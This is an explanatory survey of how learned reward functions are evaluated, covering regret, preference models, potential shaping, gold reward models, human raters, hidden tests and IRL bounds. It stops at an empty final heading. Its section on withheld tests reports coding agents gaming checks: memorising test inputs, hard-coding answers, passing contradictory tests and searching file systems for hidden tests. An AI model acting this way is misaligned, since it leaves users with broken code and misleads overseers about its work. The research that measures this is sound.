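# Evaluating Learned Reward Functions by True Reward and Optimal Baselines

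## What a learned reward function is and when it counts as misspecified

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by giving it numerical rewards for its behaviour and adjusting it to collect more of them. The rule that sets the rewards is the reward function. A programmer can write this rule in a line for a board game, but it is much less clear what to write for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Researchers therefore often infer the rule from human demonstrations, labels, or comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. A rule inferred this way is called a learned reward function.

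A learned reward function can contain mistakes that may go unnoticed until an agent has spent a long time maximising it. The usual test is therefore to train an agent on the learned reward and score its behaviour by the true reward, the reward function that expresses what people actually want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the standard that most later work uses, which is that the agent should ideally earn nearly as much true reward as it would have earned by training on the true reward directly.

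### States, actions and returns

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it with a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The transitions follow the physics of the room, which warms when the heater is on and cools when it is off. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward is +1 at each step when the temperature is within 2° of the target, and 0 otherwise. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "on below 70°, off otherwise".

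The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a thermostat that starts in the right band and never leaves it has a return of 10. If it first spends three steps warming the room, the return is 7.29. Since transitions and policies can both involve chance, we judge a policy π by its expected return J_r(π), the average return over all the runs it might produce. An optimal policy for r is any policy with the highest J_r, and there may be several.

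A policy π has two expected returns, J_r(π) under the true reward r and J_r̂(π) under the learned reward r̂, and training optimizes only J_r̂(π).

### Three kinds of data

Preferences are the most common source. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They then fitted r̂ with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that turns scores into probabilities of winning a comparison. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

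P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Only the difference between the sums counts. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. The fitting procedure adjusts r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

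loss(r̂) = −Σ ( μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1) ).

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose the first clip. These values are swapped if they chose the second, and both are ½ for a tie. A 95% prediction adds 0.05 to the sum when it is right and 3.0 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes dominate the sum. The team also assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is obviously better.

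Learning a reward from demonstrations calls for a different method, inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, explains any behaviour. The method also needs an assumption about how a person's behaviour relates to their preferences. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most algorithms use one of three assumptions, all of which amount to treating the demonstrator as optimal apart from some noise, and real people usually fit none of them. Failing to recover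 the true reward is less damaging if the aim is only good behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's when scored by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

For language models, the learned reward function is called a reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. In MDP terms, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the response, so there are usually no meaningful transitions and no discounting. The agent is the language model, which is already very capable when this training starts, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from that starting point. They again fit the reward model with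 Bradley–Terry, now on pairs of responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt therefore changes no predicted preference. So a score of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another does not mean that the first response is better, or that either is good.

### When a learned reward is misspecified

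Some error in r̂ is inevitable, so a useful definition has to pick out the errors that matter. The one used here comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Let π*_r̂ be an optimal policy for the learned reward and π*_r an optimal policy for the true one. Then r̂ is misspecified in an environment if

J_r(π*_r̂) < J_r(π*_r).

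A learned reward function r̂ is misspecified if a policy that is optimal under r̂ earns less true reward than the best possible policy. This shortfall is the regret. Both policies are scored by J_r, and the value r̂ assigns to its own optimal policy is not used.

The phrase "in an environment" is essential because the same learned reward function can be misspecified in one environment and not in another. In the thermostat example, suppose the room starts out cold and the learned reward r̂ is the temperature, so hotter is always better. The optimal policy under r̂ is to leave the heater on. In a draughty room where the heater can never get past 71°, that policy is also optimal under the true reward, so r̂ is not misspecified. In a well-insulated room, the same policy takes the temperature to 90° and earns no true reward once the temperature passes 72°, so r̂ is misspecified.

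The size of the error in r̂ is a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with a three-state example that uses average reward per step in place of discounted return. The agent starts in a common state with reward 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability p and leads to a stepping stone with reward −1. From there the agent can stay put or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. Suppose M = 100 and p = 0.01. A full circuit of the three states then takes about 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 a step, which is the best possible. Now suppose r̂ is correct everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it is +5 instead of −1. Under r̂, the circuit averages about 1.03 a step and staying on the stepping stone averages 5. The optimal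 policy for r̂ therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 a step, the lowest average any policy can get.

The transition probabilities cause much of the harm from the faulty reward r̂. If attempts to leave the common state succeeded half the time, the circuit would take four steps and average about 26 under r̂. This is far more than 5, so the same reward would produce the ideal policy.

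Preference learning is also prone to this kind of error. People like a clip partly because of where it seems to be heading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by the reward they expect afterwards, but the fitting procedure assumes they judge only the reward inside the clip, then with unlimited data the procedure recovers expected future reward instead of reward. A state that merely leads to reward is then assigned a high reward of its own. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and expected future reward. The proof that this error leads to the worst possible policy covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and promising ones are easy to stay in.

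The definition is ambiguous when r̂ has several optimal policies that differ in true return. In the extreme case, r̂ is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal for it. Whether r̂ counts as misspecified then depends on which policy training happens to reach.

An older and stricter notion, from 2022, calls a pair of reward functions "hackable" if the proxy ranks some policy strictly above another that is strictly better under the true reward. Almost every pair is hackable. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites the result that a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies alike or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a proxy can be hackable whether the trained policy does well or badly. The disagreement might concern two policies that no training run would produce. Comparing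 the two optimal policies avoids that problem but ignores every other policy.

### Why comparing the numbers does not work

The size of the numerical difference between r̂ and r is a poor guide to behaviour, so comparing them state by state is a poor substitute for training an agent, even though it takes much less computation when r is available. Multiplying the thermostat's reward by 1,000 changes it by 999 at every step in the right band, yet every policy keeps its rank. By contrast, 0.001 times the reward and −0.001 times the reward never differ by more than 0.002, but the best policy for the second keeps the room out of the comfortable band permanently. Skalse and colleagues note that, in general, εr and −εr can be arbitrarily close while ordering policies in opposite ways, unless r is constant.

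Scaling alone would be easy to correct for. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced a less obvious change, potential shaping. It takes any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′. In the discounted sum of rewards along a run from s₀ to s_T, the potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so the total added is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). With γ below 1 and a bounded Φ, the first term approaches zero as the run gets longer, and the second depends only on where the agent began. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay optimal and the near-optimal ones stay near-optimal, although the rewards for individual moves may have changed greatly.

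Potential shaping differs from an ordinary bonus because its terms cancel. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal, without discounting. A move forward followed by a move back totals −2. If each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3 points, the same pair totals +1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the move back loses an extra 3 points. The pair totals −2 again, which removes the incentive to go back and forth. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards its goal without punishing it for heading away. It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres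 in radius, around the starting point.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines two rewards as equivalent if multiplying the first by a positive number and adding potential shaping gives the second. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the transitions and wherever the agent starts. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, at least when γ is below 1 and runs never end. Any addition that is not potential shaping will, for some combination of reward and transitions, replace all the optimal policies with different ones.

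In a single fixed environment, slightly more changes to the reward are harmless. By a theorem that Skalse and colleagues use, two rewards rank all policies the same way there exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and a third change that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected value. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 or 0 on a fair coin flip is as good as one that always gives 5, but if the coin is biased in the next environment, their expected rewards differ.

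Learned rewards routinely differ from the true reward in these harmless ways because the data can't rule the differences out. For instance, comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the zero point of r̂, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before training on it. Any direct comparison of a learned reward with the true one must first remove such differences, as distance measures such as EPIC and STARC try to do.

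### Good behaviour in one environment

Training an agent and scoring it by the true reward avoids all of this, because harmless differences in r̂ don't change which policies are optimal. But the test covers only the environment in which the agent ran. Gleave and colleagues give a minimal example in which an agent can reach any of three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so its true return is the best possible and, by the definition above, r̂ is not misspecified. If A then becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least, even though it could have gone to B.

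The reward function is the same in both cases, and no amount of testing in the first environment would have exposed the fault, because an optimal agent there never has to choose between B and C. Gleave and colleagues call such results false positives. They are to be expected, because many reward functions lead to the desired behaviour in a given environment, but only a few of those match the user's preferences throughout. In the extreme case, where the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has the same expected return, so even −r, the opposite of what the user wants, gets a perfect score.

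## Choosing what stands in for the true reward

Scoring an agent by the true reward requires computing it, and anyone who could do that would have little reason to learn a reward function. Experiments therefore use a stand-in, usually a simulator's own reward, a large "gold" reward model, people's judgement of the trained agent, or tests that the agent has not seen. These differ a good deal in cost, and each can miss certain errors completely.

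### A simulator's own reward

Video games and physics simulators come with a reward that a programmer wrote, such as the game's score. Christiano and colleagues hid this reward from agents that learned only from comparisons of clips, then scored the agents by it. The experiments covered seven Atari games and eight robotics tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the rewards are simple functions of distances, positions and velocities. In each task, some agents learned from people's comparisons and others from a "synthetic oracle", a program that prefers whichever clip earned more hidden reward. A third group trained directly on the reward itself, and its scores were the target for the others.

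Episodes normally end when the robot falls over or the player dies, so even with the reward hidden, an agent could infer part of the task from the endings alone. The team removed these cues and, in most tasks, replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn like the rest of the reward.

On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels did nearly as well as those trained on the hidden reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the hidden reward, probably because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before high reward, which makes it easier to learn from. The same tendency ruins the policy in Marklund's three-state example. On the Ant task, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people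 to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

The Atari results, with 5,500 human labels per game, were more mixed. Agents trained on synthetic labels roughly matched those trained on the game's score in BeamRider and Pong, reached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it in SpaceInvaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human labels usually did as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because such short clips are confusing in that game. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the score. Random exploration rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives an untrained agent little to learn from, whereas people rewarded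 any progress towards overtaking.

Each of these human results comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs, so the wins on Ant and Enduro are suggestive at best.

This design is cheap. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the team estimated that an Atari experiment cost about $36 in labour (at the US minimum wage) and $25 in computing. Scoring the agent adds almost nothing to the cost because the simulator computes the reward anyway.

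The main weakness is that the simulator's reward is only a programmer's attempt to specify what matters. A learned reward that copies any faults in it gets a perfect score, while one that includes something the human labellers care about but the programmer left out scores lower. With synthetic labels, the same function produces the labels and the score, so the experiment tests whether a method can recover a reward from comparisons, but not whether people's comparisons reflect the right reward.

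The tasks that most need a learned reward have no simulator reward. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, and the evidence that it worked is a video.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have since applied the design to tasks with more at stake, including pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. Before a pandemic simulator can have a reward, someone has to decide how many critical cases justify a stricter lockdown. The experiment then treats that decision as correct.

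### Gold reward models

Helpful answers have no equivalent of a game score to serve as the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from earlier work with human labels. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's responses against a proxy and scored the result with the gold model.

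They used a gold model because collecting enough human labels would have been expensive. Estimating people's preferences accurately takes many labels, especially when the differences are small, and the team needed measurements at many points during training. A gold model can score any response at any time, so they could plot gold reward against optimisation.

Later studies have applied the same idea with different models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models and used each in turn as the gold model.

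Within such an experiment the gold model is the true reward by definition, so regret is well defined, but it measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model. Suppose the gold model gives a response the score r + b, where r is what people want and b is a bias, such as extra credit for long answers. A proxy trained on its labels gives r + b + e, where e is the proxy's own error. The difference between the two scores is e, because b cancels. If an agent pads its answers to raise its proxy score, its gold score rises too, and the experiment records an improvement however large b is.

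This worry applies to *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), where the gold model is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for human-written Reddit stories, and the proxies belong to the same model family. The paper acknowledges that part of the advantage it measures could reflect agreement with the gold model instead of human preference. The gold model also learned from stories by people but has to judge stories by a language model that is still being trained. The paper suggests comparing the gold model's judgments with those of the same model before fine-tuning, on pairs of human stories and pairs of early and late outputs. Even if the two models agreed, people might not agree with them.

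Taking the gold model from a different family, as Aouad and colleagues did, should help, but probably only partly. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists biases in language models that act as judges, including biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and a model's own output. Some judges reward responses that contain only punctuation or a stock opening, such as a promise to reason carefully. According to the survey, such errors can transfer between judges from different families.

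### Noiseless, noisy and human labels

An experimenter with a simulator or a gold model also has to decide how reliable its labels should be. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as better. Such noiseless labels don't show the size of a difference, because a lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 10. If some r̂ predicts every label correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so the data determine the order of the responses but not the distances between their scores. The team had to rescale their proxies afterwards, using labels that reflected the gold model's confidence.

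The alternative is to draw each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, after dividing the difference between the two rewards by a noise scale β. How often a response wins then gives some indication of how much better it is. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time when β is 1 and 62% of the time when β is 2, and the labels approach coin flips as β grows further.

For some purposes the choice hardly matters. Aouad and colleagues model the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in gold reward from M comparisons is at most

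σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

whether or not the labels are noisy. Here p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt, and K limits how far the agent may move from its starting point (measured as KL divergence). Noise affects only the constant in the matching lower bound. The reason is that errors average out: if a response faces many others, the share of comparisons it wins is a reliable score even when single labels are often wrong. The same formula also fitted their experiments with both kinds of label.

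Averaging works here because the errors are independent and the gold reward still determines which answer is more likely. Human errors often don't meet these conditions. A confusing clip from Qbert confuses everyone, so more labels of the same kind will not help. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that their contractors were inconsistent with one another, and that labels arriving at an uneven rate were bunched in narrow parts of the game. Because the Bradley–Terry formula includes none of these problems, synthetic labels usually give an optimistic picture, except where people supply useful hints that the simulator's reward lacks, as on Ant and Enduro.

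### People judging the trained agent

The most direct substitute for the true reward is human judgment of what the trained agent does. For language models, raters usually see two agents' responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. An agent's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so 50% means the raters have no overall preference. Researchers can put several agents on one scale by converting win rates to Elo ratings, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) does for saved stages of a training run. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%. A win rate alone shows which of two agents is better, but not how far either is from the best possible.

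The same paper remarks that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation used synthetic rewards, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores during training. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is too wide to reliably detect a real advantage of 3 points. Halving the margin takes 1,600 comparisons. Following a single training run through 20 stages, with 400 comparisons at each, takes 8,000, and long answers take much more than a few seconds to judge.

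Raters also disagree with each other, and an evaluator who ignores this will mistake their disagreement for failures by the agent. The research organisation METR measured this disagreement in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

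METR therefore divided all acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% scores 50%. After this correction, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the benchmark's tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, for reasons ranging from poor style to not fixing the problem. The correction assumes that noise lowers the acceptance rates of agents' and human patches by the same proportion. The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and could not respond to reviewers. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

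Dividing by a baseline cannot remove an error that all the raters share. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) notes that annotators may not want what the researchers want, and lists flattery and misleading answers among the causes of overoptimisation. If the people who provide the training labels are easily impressed by a confident tone, similar people will probably be impressed by the trained agent. In that case, the bias b from the gold-model example cancels here too, although this evaluation costs much more.

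### Tests withheld from the agent

Code can be run, so an evaluator can score a coding agent without raters. Usually, the evaluator shows the agent some of the tests and hides the rest. The pass rate on the visible tests is the proxy reward, and the pass rate on the hidden tests stands in for the true reward. Neither is a learned reward, but the gap between them measures the same kind of loss. In most of these studies, the agent optimises during the task, by running the visible tests and revising its code, rather than in a separate training stage.

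*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests, Δ = s_val − s_test. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them in single queries. The specification already requires every combination, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

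All the agents came close to a perfect visible score. With Claude Code, the hidden score was 43 to 48 points lower under each of three search strategies. The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only a fifth of the variation. Instead of writing a compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

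The gap between visible and hidden test results is smaller on smaller tasks, but it doesn't disappear. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed a hidden one. All 55 of one model's programs passed the visible tests, so it revised none of them, but five failed the hidden tests. More rounds of revision would not have helped, because no visible test was failing.

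A gap between proxy and true reward does not show that an agent cheated, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) withheld 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and checked suspicious solutions by hand. On 145 clearly stated problems, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 produced six solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two were honest attempts, one contained hard-coded answers, and three used shortcuts that work only on some inputs. Three more shortcut solutions passed the hidden tests too.

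A program that breaks on new inputs is worth less to its user whether or not the agent meant to cheat, so motive doesn't matter for scoring by true reward. It does matter for judging whether the agent exploits its reward. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) study this by altering tests to contradict the specification. For example, they change a test that requires f(2) to equal 4 so that it requires 5. They tell the agent to follow the specification, so any pass is a violation. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with two contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short LiveCodeBench problems with one altered test.

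These cheating rates depend heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests brought cheating on the SWE-bench tasks close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

The models in that study are now old. Gabor and colleagues found less reward hacking in newer Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had only moved to harder problems. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But cheating has not stopped altogether. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, sealed off an environment so that the answers could not leak, and nearly every model tested still looked for them on the hardest problems, searching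 the project's history for the official fix and the file system for hidden tests. If an evaluator leaves hidden tests on the same machine, a model may find them.

Hidden tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks in the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, which lowers the scores of correct programs, and others checked too little, which raises the scores of incomplete ones. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and together marked 249 as broken, while an automated pipeline marked 200.

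*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) gives an idea of how much overly strict tests matter. Two language models flagged tasks whose tests seemed too strict, and the researchers loosened those tests. Of the patches that had failed only because of the evaluation tests, 61% then passed. When the researchers applied the same loosening to tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of such patches passed.

Even accurate tests check only the behaviour they run. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents for a software library. When the agents could consult the test suite as they worked, they passed it with a throwaway demo that hard-coded the tested behaviour, and left the library unused or missing. METR's 24-point gap is similar evidence, since the maintainers rejected patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

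### Whether there is one true reward

All of this assumes that what people want can be written as a reward function, even if nobody has managed it. That would follow from Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Several philosophers and computer scientists disagree, and if they are right, the stand-ins above approximate a reward function that does not exist.

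*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that a reward based on the current state cannot easily express a wish to keep a promise. Suppose the owner of a thermostat has promised a guest a warm room at eight o'clock. A reward that depends only on the temperature cannot distinguish keeping the promise from breaking it. The standard reply is to add the time and the outstanding promise to the state. This works, provided someone thinks of every such fact in advance. The problem is also milder for language models, because the reward model scores the complete response.

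If the goal is a particular behaviour, a suitable reward always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives the construction: +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the desired policy would take, and −1 otherwise. This is enough for training but nearly useless for evaluation, because a harmless mistake and a disastrous one lower the total reward by the same two points. Ranking imperfect agents requires a reward that reflects preferences between all the possible outcomes, which is harder to guarantee. The paper shows that the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty do not guarantee one. Without a further axiom of additivity, representing the preferences also requires a second signal that multiplies later rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) also starts from preferences over whole histories, and discusses earlier work in which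 the discount factor varies with the state and action for a similar reason.

The deeper objection is that some values may not share a scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing down a reward function rules out incomparable outcomes, where neither is better but they are not equally good. David Silver and colleagues argue in defense of a single reward that one number can represent a weighted combination of several objectives, a claim that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes. Their argument is sound when people can agree on the weights, but if two values have no common scale, no choice of weights is correct.

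Experiments with a simulator or a gold model cannot settle this dispute, because they assume a single reward. Human data could provide evidence, but common ways of processing the data discard it. Christiano and colleagues let their raters mark two clips as impossible to compare, then left those pairs out of the data. Elo ratings also discard evidence. If raters prefer agent A to B, B to C and C to A, the win rates show the cycle, but the ratings can only rank the three agents or tie them.

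## Choosing the reference policies and computing the score

Once an evaluator has a stand-in for the true reward, an agent's true return J_r(π) is a single number. The evaluator can calculate it exactly in a small simulated task, and elsewhere usually estimates it by averaging over many runs. An agent that earns 30 is better than one that earns 20 in the same task, but the evaluator cannot tell from the number alone whether 30 is nearly perfect or no better than acting at random. The return also depends on the units of the reward, so if the programmer had multiplied every reward by 10, the same behaviour would have earned 300.

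A policy's return is meaningful only when compared with the returns of other policies. Suppose the best possible policy for a task earns 40, a policy that picks every action at random earns −60, the worst possible policy earns −100, and the policy trained on the learned reward earns 30. The trained policy can score 0.90, 0.93 or much lower, depending on which of the other policies the evaluator uses as references.

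### Regret

The simplest comparison is the regret,

J_r(π*_r) − J_r(π),

which is 40 − 30 = 10 here. Potential shaping of the true reward leaves it unchanged, but rewards ten times as large would make it 100.

Studies of learning often use the word for something else. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall over the whole of training,

Σₜ ( J_r(π*_r) − J_r(πₜ) ),

where πₜ is the agent's policy in episode t. An agent whose expected return over five episodes is 0, 20, 30, 40 and 40 has a cumulative regret of 70, although its finished policy has a regret of 0. Cumulative regret matters when mistakes during learning are costly, as they are for a robot that learns in a real kitchen. To judge a learned reward, an evaluator normally wants the regret of the finished policy, because the cumulative figure also depends on how quickly the agent learns.

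Regret can also describe single actions. Let V*(s) be the best expected true return from state s, and Q*(s, a) the best expected true return after taking action a there. The difference V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is the expected return lost by taking that action. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) add up these differences over each short clip and propose that people prefer the clip with the smaller total. Without discounting, the average total over a policy's complete runs equals the policy's regret. A regret of 10 may therefore come from ten actions that each lose 1 or from a single action that loses 10.

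Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, used a form of cumulative regret to measure how fast agents learn. They plotted normalised return during training and took the area between the curve and a line at 1. The area was smaller for agents trained on a function learned from preferences, so they learned faster than agents trained on the true reward.

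### Expected value difference

Research on inverse reinforcement learning uses regret under another name, expected value difference or EVD. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

EVD(π, R*) = V*_{R*} − V^π_{R*},

where R* is the demonstrator's reward and V is the expected return over the possible starting states. They cite uses of it going back to 2007. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives one reason for its popularity, which is that it can compare methods whose learned rewards have different mathematical forms.

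Counting how often the learned policy takes the same action as the expert is simpler, but *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) explains why this count can mislead. A few wrong actions in critical places can be disastrous. For example, a robot that copies the expert in 99 out of 100 states has 99% agreement even if it walks off a cliff in the other one. Some states also have more than one optimal action, so a robot that passes a table on the left when the expert passed on the right may have very low agreement and still earn just as much reward.

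An average over starting states can hide a large loss from one of them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a variant, inverse learning error, that takes a norm of the state-by-state differences in value, ‖V^{π_E} − V^{π̂}‖_p, where π_E is the expert's policy and π̂ the learned one. With p = ∞, the norm is the largest difference in any state. If a policy loses nothing from 99 of 100 equally likely starting states and loses 100 from the other, its EVD is 1 and the largest difference is 100.

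### Bounds without the true reward

A robot in someone's home has no access to R*, so we can't compute its regret, but we may still be able to bound it. The classic approach, from Abbeel and Ng, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the left lane or being in a collision. A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its feature counts, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. If the absolute values of the weights sum to 1 and the demonstrator is optimal, the regret cannot exceed the largest difference between the demonstrator's and the robot's count for any one feature.

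This bound allows for every possible set of weights, including absurd ones. Brown and Niekum tested it in a driving simulator with a single demonstration, in which the car avoided all collisions and changed lanes at random. The bound was 5.51 for a policy that also avoided collisions but preferred the right lane, 4.11 for one that tried to hit other cars, and 1.93 for one that ignored them. The safe policy had the worst (highest) bound because its lane use differed most from the demonstration.

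Their own method draws many reward functions at random, favoring those that explain the demonstrations better, and computes the policy's EVD under each. It then takes a high quantile of the results, called the value at risk. With 1,000 samples, the 95% quantile would be the 950th smallest EVD, but a correction for the limited number of samples raises it to the 961st. In the driving test, the bounds were in the right order, at 0.85 for the safe driver, 1.09 for the inattentive one and 2.44 for the one that aimed at other cars.

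They also compared the method with an older theoretical guarantee on 200 random grid worlds. With one demonstration, the new bound was 0.94 and the older one was 142.6. Each cell in these grids has exactly one feature and γ is 0.9, so no policy can lose more than 10, and a bound of 142.6 is uninformative. The older bound shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so it would need about 200 of them to get below 10 and, by the paper's calculation, 23,146 to reach 0.94. The new bound was correct in 98% of trials.

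However, the new bound depends on a model of the demonstrator. When one action in five was random but the model assumed a nearly perfect expert, the bound was often too low. The assumption that the feature list covers everything the demonstrator cares about is probably a bigger problem. If the list omits something, none of the sampled rewards includes it, and the bound can be low even for a policy that does great harm.

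*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to choose questions for the demonstrator, aiming to lower it. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses it to decide when a robot can stop asking. That decision requires a threshold, but a threshold in raw reward units has no clear meaning because the scale of a reward is arbitrary.

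### Normalised scores

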